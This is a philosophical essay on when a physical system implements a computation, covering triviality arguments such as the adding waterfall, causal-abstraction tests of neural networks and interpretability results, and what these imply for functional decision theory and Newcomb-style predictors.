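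This requirement makes it possible to prove that some systems compute and others don't. Each abstract state must correspond to a whole region of physical states, to leave room for small errors. Some smooth transformations of a disc can then run every program, but no area-preserving transformation of a finite space can. A machine that counts upwards forever needs infinitely many separate regions, each of which moves into the next. Since the total area is finite, the regions must eventually get smaller whatever code the observer chooses, and an area-preserving transformation can't fit a region into a smaller one.

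Wolpert and Korbel impose a similar limit in their account of decoding. Their encoding map assigns each abstract state a set of physical states, and the sets don't overlap. A physical system emulates a computation if, from anywhere in the set for one abstract state, it moves into the set for the correct later state. They observe that researchers very often tacitly require that the maps not hide any substantial computing. Otherwise, in the extreme case, the encoder could work out the final answer and the system would only have to leave it unchanged. Wolpert and Korbel suggest limiting the maps to polynomial time or memory, which users need anyway to set up the system and read the result quickly enough.

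They admit a drawback, which is that we might want the maps to be as powerful as the computation when the computation takes longer than polynomial time. They propose that we could then require only that the maps reduce to the computation in polynomial time. This seems to bring back the original problem, because an encoder that powerful could find the answer before the physical system had done anything.

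### Adding with a waterfall

Suppose we want Niagara to add two numbers from 0 to 7. Each number has three binary digits, so there are 64 possible pairs. We pick 64 starting states and number them from 0 to 63. To encode a pair, we write the two numbers' digits side by side and read them as one binary number. For 3 (011) and 5 (101) we get 011101, which is 29, so we start the water in *s*₂₉ and it ends in *t*₂₉. We then look up *t*₂₉ in a table.

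| Pair | Start | End | Table for adding | Table for multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | *s*₀ | *t*₀ | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 5 | *s*₂₉ | *t*₂₉ | 8 | 15 |
| 5, 3 | *s*₄₃ | *t*₄₃ | 8 | 15 |
| 6, 1 | *s*₄₉ | *t*₄₉ | 7 | 6 |
| 7, 7 | *s*₆₃ | *t*₆₃ | 14 | 49 |

The full adding table has 64 rows. Each sum takes four binary digits, so the table contains 256 bits, which are all the sums of numbers up to 7. If we wrote "29" on a slip of paper and looked that up instead of using the water, we would get the same answer. We can make the waterfall multiply by changing only the table. There are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) ways to fill in the table with four-bit answers, and the water fits all of them equally well.

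The encoder could do the adding instead. If it sends 3 and 5 to *s*₈, the decoder only has to read off the 8. Egri-Nagy (2016), in *Finite Computational Structures and Implementations*, remarks that with suitable labels any function can "piggyback" on the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

An electronic adder for the same numbers has six input wires and four output wires. Its code has two rules, that high voltage means 1 and low voltage means 0, and the same two rules are enough for an adder that handles 32-digit binary numbers. For numbers of that length, the waterfall's table would need 2⁶⁴ rows, or about 18 billion billion. A user could avoid the table by recovering the two numbers from the water's final state and adding them, but then she would be doing the addition herself.

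Addition is easy enough that a translator limited to polynomial time could do it itself. So could one limited to log *n* bits of memory, because adding in columns only requires remembering a carry and the current place. To find out whether a system adds, we need a weaker translator, such as one that converts each digit separately.

### What the physical states carry

In their robust mapping account, Anderson and Piccinini address the same problem by considering information instead of how much computation the translation takes. As Kersten explains, they use four criteria. The first is that states of the physical system map to states of the computation, and that the system's lawful behaviour generates the computation's behaviour. The second is that every step of the computation corresponds to one or more lawful physical changes. The third, physical-computational equivalence, is the equal-information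 requirement that the warming rock failed. The fourth is that an agent could use the system to compute.

A description that meets only the first two criteria is "weak", one that also meets the third is "robust", and one that meets all four is "strong". A robust description is enough for the system to count as computing. In *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini conclude that their account rules out the claim that every system performs many computations, as well as the claim that every system performs at least one.

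The adding waterfall fails the third criterion. The final state *t*₂₉ shows that the numbers were 3 and 5, but the answer 8 alone leaves seven possible pairs. The water carries information about the computation that the abstract state lacks. Kersten reports that Anderson and Piccinini reject a construction modelled on Chalmers's for the same reason. In Chalmers's rock with a clock and a dial, for instance, the exact positions show how the system reached its current state, but the label "B" doesn't.

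This test has an advantage over counting computational resources because it works on 64 cases as well as on billions. But on its own it seems to miss Aaronson's original example. Suppose we ask the waterfall for the first number together with the sum (dropping any carry out of the third digit), so that 3 and 4 give 3 and 7. Each of the 64 pairs now has a different answer. We can work out the starting pair from either the label "3, 7" or the water's final state, so the two carry the same information, yet the decoder still has to do the adding. The fourth criterion would catch this case, since nobody could use the water to add without doing the addition themselves, but Anderson and Piccinini don't require a system to meet that criterion to count as computing.

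### When water does help

Water can contribute to a computation if someone sets it up well. *Pattern Recognition in a Bucket*, an entry in the online catalogue List of Physical Visualizations, describes an experiment that Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka published in 2003. They put a tank of water on an overhead projector and used four Lego motors to shake it in response to an input signal. A camera recorded the ripples and sent the data to a perceptron, a simple program that adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The perceptron distinguished the spoken words "zero" and "one" much more accurately with the water than without it.

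However, a larger program could recognise the words without any water. How much the water contributes is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on what the translator could have done alone. I don't think this is much of an objection, since the difference in size between a two-line code and a table with 18 billion billion rows is large enough for most purposes.

A more serious problem is that the test is of little use for small functions. Adding two numbers below 8 and looking something up in a table of 64 rows both take almost no effort. We can't appeal to growth rates, because the number of inputs is fixed. Aaronson discusses the same difficulty for chess. Perfect play on an ordinary board might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, but that number is fixed, so complexity theory applies only to chess generalized to boards of any size. He answers that results about growth usually explain what happens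 at ordinary sizes too, unless the fixed overhead turns out to be absurd.

We also have to decide which larger problem a small one belongs to. Aaronson's example is whether 432,150 is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself), which is hard as a question about large numbers in general but easy as one about numbers that end in 0. For chess, a defender of the test can ignore how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem and compare the actual numbers of steps, because nobody could carry out 10⁶⁰ of them. This defense doesn't work for an AND gate, because its whole table has only four rows.

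A single run is the extreme case. If we only want the waterfall to choose one move in one position, we can label its final state with that move. One reader of David Manheim's *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* suggested measuring the length of descriptions instead of running time. The measure would be the length of the shortest program that prints a record of someone's brain activity when given a record of a sandstorm, divided by the length of the shortest program that prints the brain record unaided. A ratio near 0 would suggest that the sand mirrors the brain, while a ratio near 1 would mean that it contributes nothing. This would work for a single run if the record is long, but the reader couldn't see how to choose a format for the records without relying on what people find easy to interpret.

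### Which costs to count

Looking up an answer in a table takes little computation once someone has made the table. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) gives the example of a child multiplying 771 by 81. She knows 8 times 7 by heart and works out the rest in steps, but if she had memorised every product of two- and three-digit numbers, she wouldn't have to calculate at all. According to the paper, a program that consists of a huge table has all the computation packed into its code. The waterfall's decoder looks very fast if we ignore the computation needed to make its table.

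The best reply is to give the same table to the person without the waterfall. She can then answer just as quickly, so the waterfall still contributes nothing to the adding. It might contribute memory, however. Cotler and Rezchikov grant that their trivial machine serves as a memory and a counter, and someone who kept forgetting her two numbers could similarly store them in the water if she could read them back. Whether a system helps can therefore depend on whether we count memory as well as time.

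Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on scrambled data without unscrambling it first, raises a harder problem. The result is easy to read with the key, but as far as anyone knows, no feasible amount of computing would be enough to read it without the key. In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, Jessica Taylor imagines a conscious program running under this encryption while someone moves the key further and further away and finally destroys it. She argues that the program probably stays conscious, since it would be strange if moving the key by a centimetre, or destroying it when it is a light-year away, made the difference.

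A defender of the test has to say whether a simple decoder must only exist or whether somebody must be able to find it. I think existence is the better standard for what the machine is doing. The key to an encrypted predictor is short compared with the work the machine does, whether or not anyone has it, whereas the waterfall's table is as long as the list of answers. But an agent who wants to learn what the predictor is computing needs a decoder she can find.

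When the codes for reading a gate as AND and as OR are equally short, their length can't settle which function the gate computes. Anderson and Piccinini say that their account makes computation determinate. It seems to exclude both readings of Shagrir's three-voltage gate, because a low output carries more information about the inputs than a 0 that can also stand for a middle output. But swapping 0 and 1 on an ordinary two-voltage gate changes neither how the voltages are grouped nor the information they carry, so the account allows both readings.

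### Brains, predictors and twins

Manheim argues that a list of consecutive whole numbers would "implement" any program just as well as Putnam's rock does, if each number is matched to a step of the program. Like Copeland on Searle's wall, he concludes that the computing happened wherever somebody ran the program to make the list of matches. A reader objected that a brain can think without anyone interpreting it, so it is unclear why popcorn should need an interpreter. Another complained that Manheim had ruled out some readings without explaining what computation is. Manheim answered that he can point to something that isn't computing without defining computation, just as he can point to something that isn't burning without defining fire.

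That answers the complaint about definitions, but the objection about brains needs a different reply. A brain has its own translators, since eyes and ears turn events into signals and muscles turn signals into movements. We can ask how much of the computation those parts do, even if nobody is watching. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) similarly requires a computing system to have physically organised ways of writing states in and reading them out. A rock in flight has no such parts, so the claim that it computes its own path is the observer's projection.

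Many of the cases that worry decision theorists differ greatly in how much computation the translation requires. To read an agent's choice off the table under the boxes, somebody would first have to work out what she will choose, so the table is no reason to abandon FDT's distinction between predictors and ordinary objects. The test also helps with a twin whose chip uses low voltage for 1 where the agent's uses high. Translating between the two machines only requires flipping each digit, which isn't enough to decide whether to cooperate, so the twin's machine must be making the decision.

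The comparison also helps us find where a computation takes place. Suppose a predictor watches a waterfall and decodes it with a program that simulates the agent. The forecast depends on the agent's decision function only because the decoder simulates the agent, and the predictor could forecast just as well without watching the water.

It is harder to tell whether a physical system computes a simple decision. Suppose the small decision procedure that two people share, on Soares's view, assigns one of two acts to each of four situations. The whole function then fits in a four-row table, and almost anything with four distinguishable states would match it under a code about as short as the procedure itself.

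## A small neural network that compares pairs: testing by intervention

Someone with access to a system's internal parts can also investigate how it reaches a decision by changing one part in the middle of a run and checking whether the result changes as it should under the algorithm. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts already suggested this test.

Researchers can read and overwrite every number inside an artificial neural network, but nobody can intervene so freely on a brain. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses such networks to develop an account of when a system implements a computation. The account is based on causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a detailed system and on a simpler model of it have matching effects.

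### The task and the circuit

The example comes from psychology. A child sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the shapes differ and the faces differ, but no if the shapes differ and the faces match. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, while pigeons have not shown that they can.

The obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. As a circuit, it needs three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Let *A*₁ to *A*₄ be the four objects, each 0 or 1. One gate computes *B*₁ from *A*₁ and *A*₂, another computes *B*₂ from *A*₃ and *A*₄, and a third computes the answer *C* from *B*₁ and *B*₂. If the input is 1, 0, 1, 1, then *B*₁ = 0 and *B*₂ = 1, so *C* = 0.

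Geiger and colleagues treat the circuit as a causal model, a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. An intervention replaces one of these rules with a constant. For example, if we hold *B*₂ at 0, it no longer depends on *A*₃ and *A*₄, but *C* still depends on *B*₂.

### A network with thirteen variables

The detailed system is a neural network with four inputs (*X*₁ to *X*₄), two hidden rows of four variables each (*U*₁ to *U*₄ and *V*₁ to *V*₄) and one output, *Y*. Every variable after the inputs takes a weighted sum of the row before it and replaces a negative total with 0. These are the weights from the inputs to the first hidden row:

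| | *U*₁ | *U*₂ | *U*₃ | *U*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X*₁ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| *X*₂ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *X*₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| *X*₄ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

And these are the weights from the first hidden row to the second:

| | *V*₁ | *V*₂ | *V*₃ | *V*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *U*₁ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| *U*₂ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| *U*₃ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *U*₄ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The weights from *V*₁, *V*₂, *V*₃ and *V*₄ to *Y* are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. (The paper prints the last two without minus signs, but the example fails without them, and they are there in the larger network it simplifies, from *Causal Abstraction* (2023).)

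*U*₁ is above 0 only if *X*₁ is larger than *X*₂, and *U*₂ only if *X*₂ is larger than *X*₁. Their sum, *p*, is therefore the gap between the first two inputs. *U*₃ and *U*₄ likewise add up to the gap *q* between the last two. The second hidden row computes *p* − *q* and *q* − *p* (each set to 0 if negative), along with *p* and *q*. The output *Y* is |*p* − *q*| − 0.99(*p* + *q*), or 0 if that is negative. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, *Y* is 0.01 if exactly one pair differs and 0 otherwise.

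To find the circuit in the network, we match each *X* to the corresponding *A*. We read *B*₁ as 1 if *U*₁ and *U*₂ are equal, *B*₂ as 1 if *U*₃ and *U*₄ are equal, and *C* as 1 if *Y* is 0. The second hidden row corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

### One swap at both levels

The usual test is an interchange intervention. We run the system on a "base" input and on a "source" input, then copy a variable's value from the source run into the base run and let the base run continue. Suppose the base is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the source is 0, 0, 0, 1. In the circuit, copying *B*₂ changes it from 1 to 0. In the network, we copy *U*₃ and *U*₄ instead, which changes them from 0, 0 to 0, 1.

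| Run | *B*₁, *B*₂ | *C* | *U*₁ to *U*₄ | *V*₁ to *V*₄ | *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 |
| Source | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 |
| Base after the swap | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

After the swap, the weighted sum for *Y* is −1.98, so *Y* is 0 and we read *C* as 1. The circuit and the network both switch to "same relation", though the input hasn't changed.

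Every other swap works too. The values of *p* and *q* are each 0 or 1, whichever run they come from, so there are only four cases, and *Y* is 0 in exactly the two where *p* and *q* are equal.

The match would fail if we could set the hidden variables to any numbers. Suppose all four inputs are 0 and we set *U*₃ and *U*₄ both to 1. They are equal, so we read *B*₂ as 1, and the circuit outputs 1. But *q* is now 2 and *Y* is 0.02, so we read *C* as 0. No input produces this combination, because at least one of *U*₃ and *U*₄ is always 0. Geiger and colleagues count only interventions that use values the system reaches on some input.

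### Exact transformation, constructive abstraction and translation

Call the detailed system *L* and the simpler model *H*. Let Run(*L*, *i*) be the values that all of *L*'s variables take after an intervention *i*. An exact transformation is a pair of maps, τ from states of *L* to states of *H*, and ω from interventions on *L* to interventions on *H*, such that

τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*))

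for every intervention *i* that ω covers. In other words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the detailed system and then translate, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the simple model. The maps may leave out some of *L*'s states and interventions, but every state and intervention of *H* that we are considering must have a counterpart in *L*. In the swap above, *i* sets the inputs to 1, 0, 1, 1 and the pair *U*₃, *U*₄ to 0, 1, while ω(*i*) sets the same inputs and *B*₂ = 0. Both sides of the equation come to *B*₁ = 0, *B*₂ = 0 and *C* = 1, with the inputs unchanged.

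*H* is a constructive abstraction of *L* if we can get such maps by grouping *L*'s variables. Each variable of *H* has its own group, no two groups overlap, and a rule for each group turns the values of its variables into a value of the corresponding variable of *H*. We can leave some of *L*'s variables out, as we did with the second hidden row.

A translation redescribes *L* with new variables, so that each complete state in the old description corresponds to exactly one in the new. *H* is an abstraction under translation of *L* if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of *L*. Geiger and colleagues propose that implementation is abstraction under translation, relative to "a suitable class" of translations. The definition relates two causal models, so applying it to a brain first requires a causal model of the brain.

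### Why trained networks need a translation

The weights above are hand-picked to make the circuit easy to find. Training optimizes weights only for correct answers, and it tends to spread each piece of information over many neurons that also carry other information.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny example. A network has to compute AND for two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Its two hidden neurons hold

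*x*₁ cos 20° − *x*₂ sin 20° and *x*₁ sin 20° + *x*₂ cos 20°,

and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. An obvious algorithm for AND stores the two inputs separately and answers "true" if both are 1, so we might guess that each neuron stores one input.

Let the base input be 0, 1 and the source input be 1, 1. If we copy the algorithm's first stored input from source to base, the algorithm holds 1 and 1 and outputs "true". In the network, the two neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94 on the base input, and the first neuron holds 0.60 on the source input. If we copy 0.60 into the first neuron on the base input, the total is 1.54 and the network outputs "false", so the guess was wrong. But if we rotate the pair of values back by 20°, the two new coordinates are exactly *x*₁ and *x*₂. If we then replace the base's first coordinate with the source's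 and rotate forward again, the network outputs "true".

In a trained network, nobody knows the angle in advance. The paper's method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to adjust a rotation until swaps in the rotated coordinates have the effects that the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For a network trained on the pair-comparison task, the learned rotation scored 100%. Grouping the neurons without a rotation was not enough to find the circuit.

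A perfect score can still be misleading about what a network stores. The same method scored 100% on a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The algorithm had a variable for the relation between the two words, but closer analysis showed that the matching part of the network stored the identity of each word separately. In the pair-comparison network, by contrast, the part that matched "the first two are equal" could not be split into a separate part for each object.

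### A circuit that never compares the second pair

Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit that does the pair-comparison task. One component, *D*₁, compares the first pair. Another, *D*₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and *C* copies that answer. No other component uses the result from *D*₁, and no component compares the second pair by itself.

We can still translate this circuit into the one with three gates. We read *B*₁ off *D*₁ and define *B*₂ as 1 whenever *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, *D*₁ and *D*₂ are both 0, so *B*₂ is 1, which is correct. But this translation depends on what we count as an intervention. To set *B*₁ to 1, we have to fix *D*₁ at 1 and also replace *D*₂ with a new component that compares only *A*₃ and *A*₄. Those changes have the right effect on *C*, so if we allow this translation, the odd circuit implements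 the three-gate algorithm. The translation takes one gate, so a limit on how much computing a translation may do would have to be very strict to exclude it.

### Every algorithm for the task

With no limit on translations, the result is much more general. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any neural network then implements any algorithm for the task it performs, given five assumptions:

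1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different values in every layer.
3. For each possible output, every layer has some setting that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network performs the task.

These conditions are mild. For example, the paper shows that a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) almost certainly satisfies the second condition before training, if we ignore rounding.

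The assumptions suggest why the theorem holds. If a layer's state identifies the input, a translation can read any of the algorithm's variables off it. A swap combines pieces of two runs, and the combination usually isn't a state that any input produces. The translation can therefore send it wherever we like, including to a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. Chalmers's fake prime tester relied on a similar trick, but it printed 0 whatever happened. Here the network's output really does change when we intervene, so Chalmers's strong conditionals are no defence. (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with the wider problem of interventions that push a network into states it doesn't normally reach.)

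The theorem is narrower than Putnam's claim about rocks because it keeps the network's actual inputs and outputs. It doesn't imply, for example, that a network for comparing pairs also plays chess. It is closer to Putnam's more limited claim about systems that already have the right input-output behaviour.

A translation might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the pair-comparison task, with each object coded as four numbers. When they used rotations as translations, the network matched the three-gate algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third, which seemed to show where the network did its comparing. When they used a reversible neural network with ten layers instead, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Their most complex translations scored over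 80% even when the pair-comparing network was untrained, with random weights.

For one algorithm, which stores the first object and does everything else in a single step, no translation scored much above 50%, about what guessing would give. Further tests suggested that the translating network was too small, since the pair-comparing network's hidden layers did seem to encode the first object.

They found the same thing in language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only those with at least 160 million learned the task. Yet they could match the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for models with random weights. The largest model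 began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer translation matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training. Rotations came close to this only once the model had finished training.

A random network can't complete the sentence, so the translation must be supplying the skill, much as the waterfall's decoder supplied the chess. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, since they fail its fifth assumption. The translation scored low on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared while it was being learned, which suggests a way to rule out translations like this one.

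### Prediction as the standard

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition. They hold that an abstraction under any translation at all provides everything a causal explanation of a fixed set of behaviours could. With it, we know which operations on the network have which effects on the output, and we can carry out one operation without disturbing the others. They are therefore willing to say that the network implements all those algorithms, and that the odd circuit implements the three-gate one.

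They argue that not every implementation explains something. We see only a small sample of what a system does, and we usually want to know what it will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child who can compare shapes and faces sees a pair of arrows. If she has learned the three-gate algorithm, she only has to recognise whether the arrows point the same way, and the rest of the procedure still works. If she fails, we would conclude that what we had found in her head represented "same expression" at best, not sameness in general.

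On this approach, a translation is worth using if it relies on distinctions that the system uses, because otherwise the match won't carry over to new cases. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear translations helped to predict how models would handle changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. Linear translations include rotations, stretching and shearing. Geiger and colleagues don't require translations to be linear, and they expect the right limits on translations to differ between brains and artificial networks and from task to task.

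They also say that the theorem's translations were too contrived even for multi-layered reversible networks to learn. That is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object. For the others, the networks learned translations that worked on test data, as long as it resembled the training data. The failure with new names is better evidence for their position.

Another reply would be to allow only translations that fit what the states represent, as semantic accounts do. Geiger and colleagues point out that a state inside a system often gets its content from its causal role, which depends on the algorithm the system implements. An account of representation could therefore help choose the algorithm only if it didn't depend on that role.

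The forum post *small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows why testing on new inputs matters even without a clever translation. It describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1. Only the first affects the output. A simpler model in which the second input determines the output still passes the intervention test, because the two models can't be distinguished on these inputs. But when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the simpler model wrongly predicts 0. One commenter suggested adding the condition "the inputs are equal" to the simpler model. The post's author replied that this would fix the predictions, but the model would still represent the wrong input as the cause.

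### Simple translations can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that rotations and other linear maps, which might have seemed safe after the 2025 theorem, can also produce spurious matches.

Their thought experiment is a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but has no effect on the rest of the model. To put numbers on it, let *g* be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let *n* be a number that makes the model write "is" when negative and "are" when positive. Both subjects are singular, so *n* is −1 for each. We can also describe the state with two new coordinates, *r* = *g* and *s* = *n* − *g*. For "man", *r* is −1 and *s* is 0. For "woman", *r* is 1 and *s* is −2. If we copy *r* from "woman" into "man", we get *r* = 1 and *s* = 0. Then *n*, which equals *s* + *r*, is 1, and the model writes "The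 man are". The gender neuron still has no effect on the verb, but changing *r* while keeping *s* fixed also changes *n*, which makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb.

The paper calls such a match a parasite feature. It needs one direction in the network's activations that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and the two can be unrelated. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear translation can always join the two directions if the inputs separate cleanly enough, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

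Their most telling experiment tests whether a language model carries the one when it adds. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. If it uses the column method, it should have a variable for the carry. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying that variable from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using only rotations had failed to find this variable. The swaps worked well once Sutter and colleagues added just a linear map on two of the rotated coordinates.

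They then deleted those two dimensions from the model's activations. If the model relied on them to carry, it should have added incorrectly without them. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this doesn't prove that the dimensions were unused, but it is strong evidence that the swaps had created a carry where the model wasn't using one. The same method could also make the supposed carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no carry would do.

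Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, identify which translations preserve every constructive abstraction built on a given division of a system's variables into blocks. We can recode each block separately, in any reversible way, and then rearrange the variables, as long as we keep track of where each block has gone. Any other translation breaks at least one of the abstractions. For example, suppose we replace the first of two binary variables with a variable that is 1 when the two differ, and keep the second unchanged. Setting the original first variable to 0 then becomes copying the second new variable into the first, which doesn't set anything to a fixed value.

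This rule would exclude the circuit that never compares the second pair, because its translation mixes *D*₁ and *D*₂. But if each neuron is its own block, the rule also excludes the 20° rotation that revealed how the AND network works. We can use the rule to choose translations only after we decide what the parts are.

FDT's advice about twins and predictors needs such a standard whenever the machines are not exact copies. If any translation were allowed, any two networks that make the same choices would count as running the same algorithm, however differently they work. Geiger and colleagues' standard suits an agent facing a predictor fairly well, because she wants to know whether the forecast would still match her choice in situations that haven't come up. If a translation learned from some decisions still works on quite different ones, and deleting the part it identifies makes the forecasts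 fail, she has good reason to think the predictor is using her procedure. But two investigators who permit different translations could find different algorithms in the same predictor, and both algorithms could pass every swap the investigators try.

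## Two calculators with opposite signs, and Newcomb's problem

An agent who follows FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem only if the predictor's forecast depends on her decision function. If two investigators can find different algorithms in the same predictor, they may give her opposite advice. MacAskill (2019) used a pair of calculators to make this objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

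One calculator is ordinary. The other comes from a foreign country and is identical, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If you type 6,288 + 1,048 into both, the ordinary one shows 7,336 and the foreign one shows −7,336.

Whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on what the minus sign means in the foreign country. If it means what it means here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result, which is a different function. If people there instead put the sign in front of positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, both calculators add, and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which algorithm the foreign calculator is really running, only two physical processes that can be interpreted in more than one way.

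He then applies this to a predictor who simulates you. Somebody has to interpret the simulation's physical output too, and he thinks the choice of interpretation is arbitrary. On one interpretation, the simulation ran your algorithm, so under FDT you should take one box. On another, it ran a different algorithm, so under FDT its match with your choice is a mere correlation and you should take both boxes, even though the predictor and the money are the same.

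MacAskill says the best response would be an account of physical computation that gives FDT's defenders the answers they want. He doubts they will find one, because most accounts rely on mappings and so imply that one process can run many algorithms at once.

### What a different reading changes

The advice may not flip as easily as he suggests. Suppose the simulation ends by turning on a green or a red light, and a machine fills the closed box if the light is green.

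| Your choice | Light | Closed box | If green means "one box" | If green means "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Green | Full | Simulation outputs "one box" | Simulation outputs "two boxes" |
| Both boxes | Red | Empty | Simulation outputs "two boxes" | Simulation outputs "one box" |

The simulation computes your function if green means "one box", and the opposite function if green means "two boxes". On either reading, the box is full in the top row and empty in the bottom row, so you should take one box, provided that your function and its opposite vary together. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes subjunctive dependence as a relation between implementations of the same function, and on that wording MacAskill's objection succeeds. If related functions count too, the objection fails here, because the output of a function determines the output of its opposite.

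In the comments on MacAskill's paper, the researcher Stuart Armstrong agrees that FDT is indeterminate but doesn't think the calculators show it. He calls them isomorphic, meaning that a consistent relabelling turns one's behaviour into the other's. He imagines a simulation that answers in French. You compare the outcome in which you output "one-box" and it outputs "une boîte" with the outcome in which you output "two-box" and it outputs "deux boîtes", and you choose the better one. You and the simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but Armstrong ignores those differences because the money doesn't depend on them, though they would matter if it did.

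This is a good answer when two readings differ only in their labels, but it is less helpful when they group physical states differently. Suppose you decide with a gate that computes OR on one grouping of its voltages and XOR on another, and the predictor uses an ordinary XOR gate. No relabelling turns OR into XOR. On the XOR grouping, you and the predictor compute the same function. On the OR grouping, your functions agree on three of the four possible inputs, and FDT has no rule for whether the predictor's output would have changed with yours.

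MacAskill's calculators differ physically, since one displays a minus sign and the other doesn't. The objection fails if the predictor instead builds an exact duplicate of you, because any mapping we apply to both of you gives the same function. It would fail for Carlsmith's twins for the same reason.

If computation depends on users, two identical calculators might compute different functions because their owners follow opposite conventions. Someone could likewise interpret you and your duplicate differently, but you have no reason to do so when you are choosing between boxes. Most predictors aren't duplicates, however, and a simulation on silicon chips needs a different mapping from physical states to computational states than the brain it simulates.

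### Whether other theories need the same fact

Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's paper, grants that the lack of an account of logical counterfactuals is a big challenge for FDT. But he thinks that, even apart from FDT, he needs there to be facts about which computations a system is running. He believes that whether an organism is suffering depends on the computations inside it, and that view requires such facts. He also needs them for anthropic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which observer you are. If you might be one of several copies, you have to know which systems count as copies before you can divide your confidence among them.

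This means MacAskill must accept more to keep his position, though he could do so, as Searle would. A theory of mind may also need a different fact from the one FDT needs. Bishop's stripped-down robot, for example, might share your experiences without computing your decision function.

Demski also suggests that logical counterfactuals may be subjective, as probabilities are for a Bayesian. Two reasonable people can start with different probabilities, so a decision problem already lacks a single correct description. He admits that adding more indeterminacy makes things worse. Disagreements about logical counterfactuals are also harder to settle. People who start with different opinions about a predictor's accuracy can watch its record and usually come to agree, but no record can show who is right about what it would have forecast if a function had given an output it never gives.

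Demski's comparison with CDT is more persuasive. CDT also takes a causal diagram as given and doesn't explain how we learn it. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. Whenever the robot changes its move, the simulation's move changes too. The robot might find it easier to learn that it directly controls the simulation than to learn that they run on separate computers and can't affect each other.

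### Controlling the US economy

MacAskill also worries about cases where many things run the same algorithm. Suppose some process in the US economy happens to match the algorithm you use to choose between boxes. In the impossible world where your algorithm gives a different output, the economy also behaves differently. Under FDT, you would then have to consider the effect on the economy, which is clearly irrelevant to your choice.

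Chalmers requires separate, interacting parts, which rules out an accidental match with a whole brain. If some section of the economy had all the right parts and connections, and the same inputs as you, it would in effect be a simulation of you. An FDT agent might then reasonably care about it for the same reason she cares about her twin.

The claim that agents control what their algorithms output is harder to defend for simple decision procedures. Suppose you take one box only if the predictor is reliable and the closed box might contain more than the open one, and a central bank raises interest rates only if inflation is high and unemployment is low. Both rules compute the AND function, but nobody thinks your choice of boxes controls interest rates.

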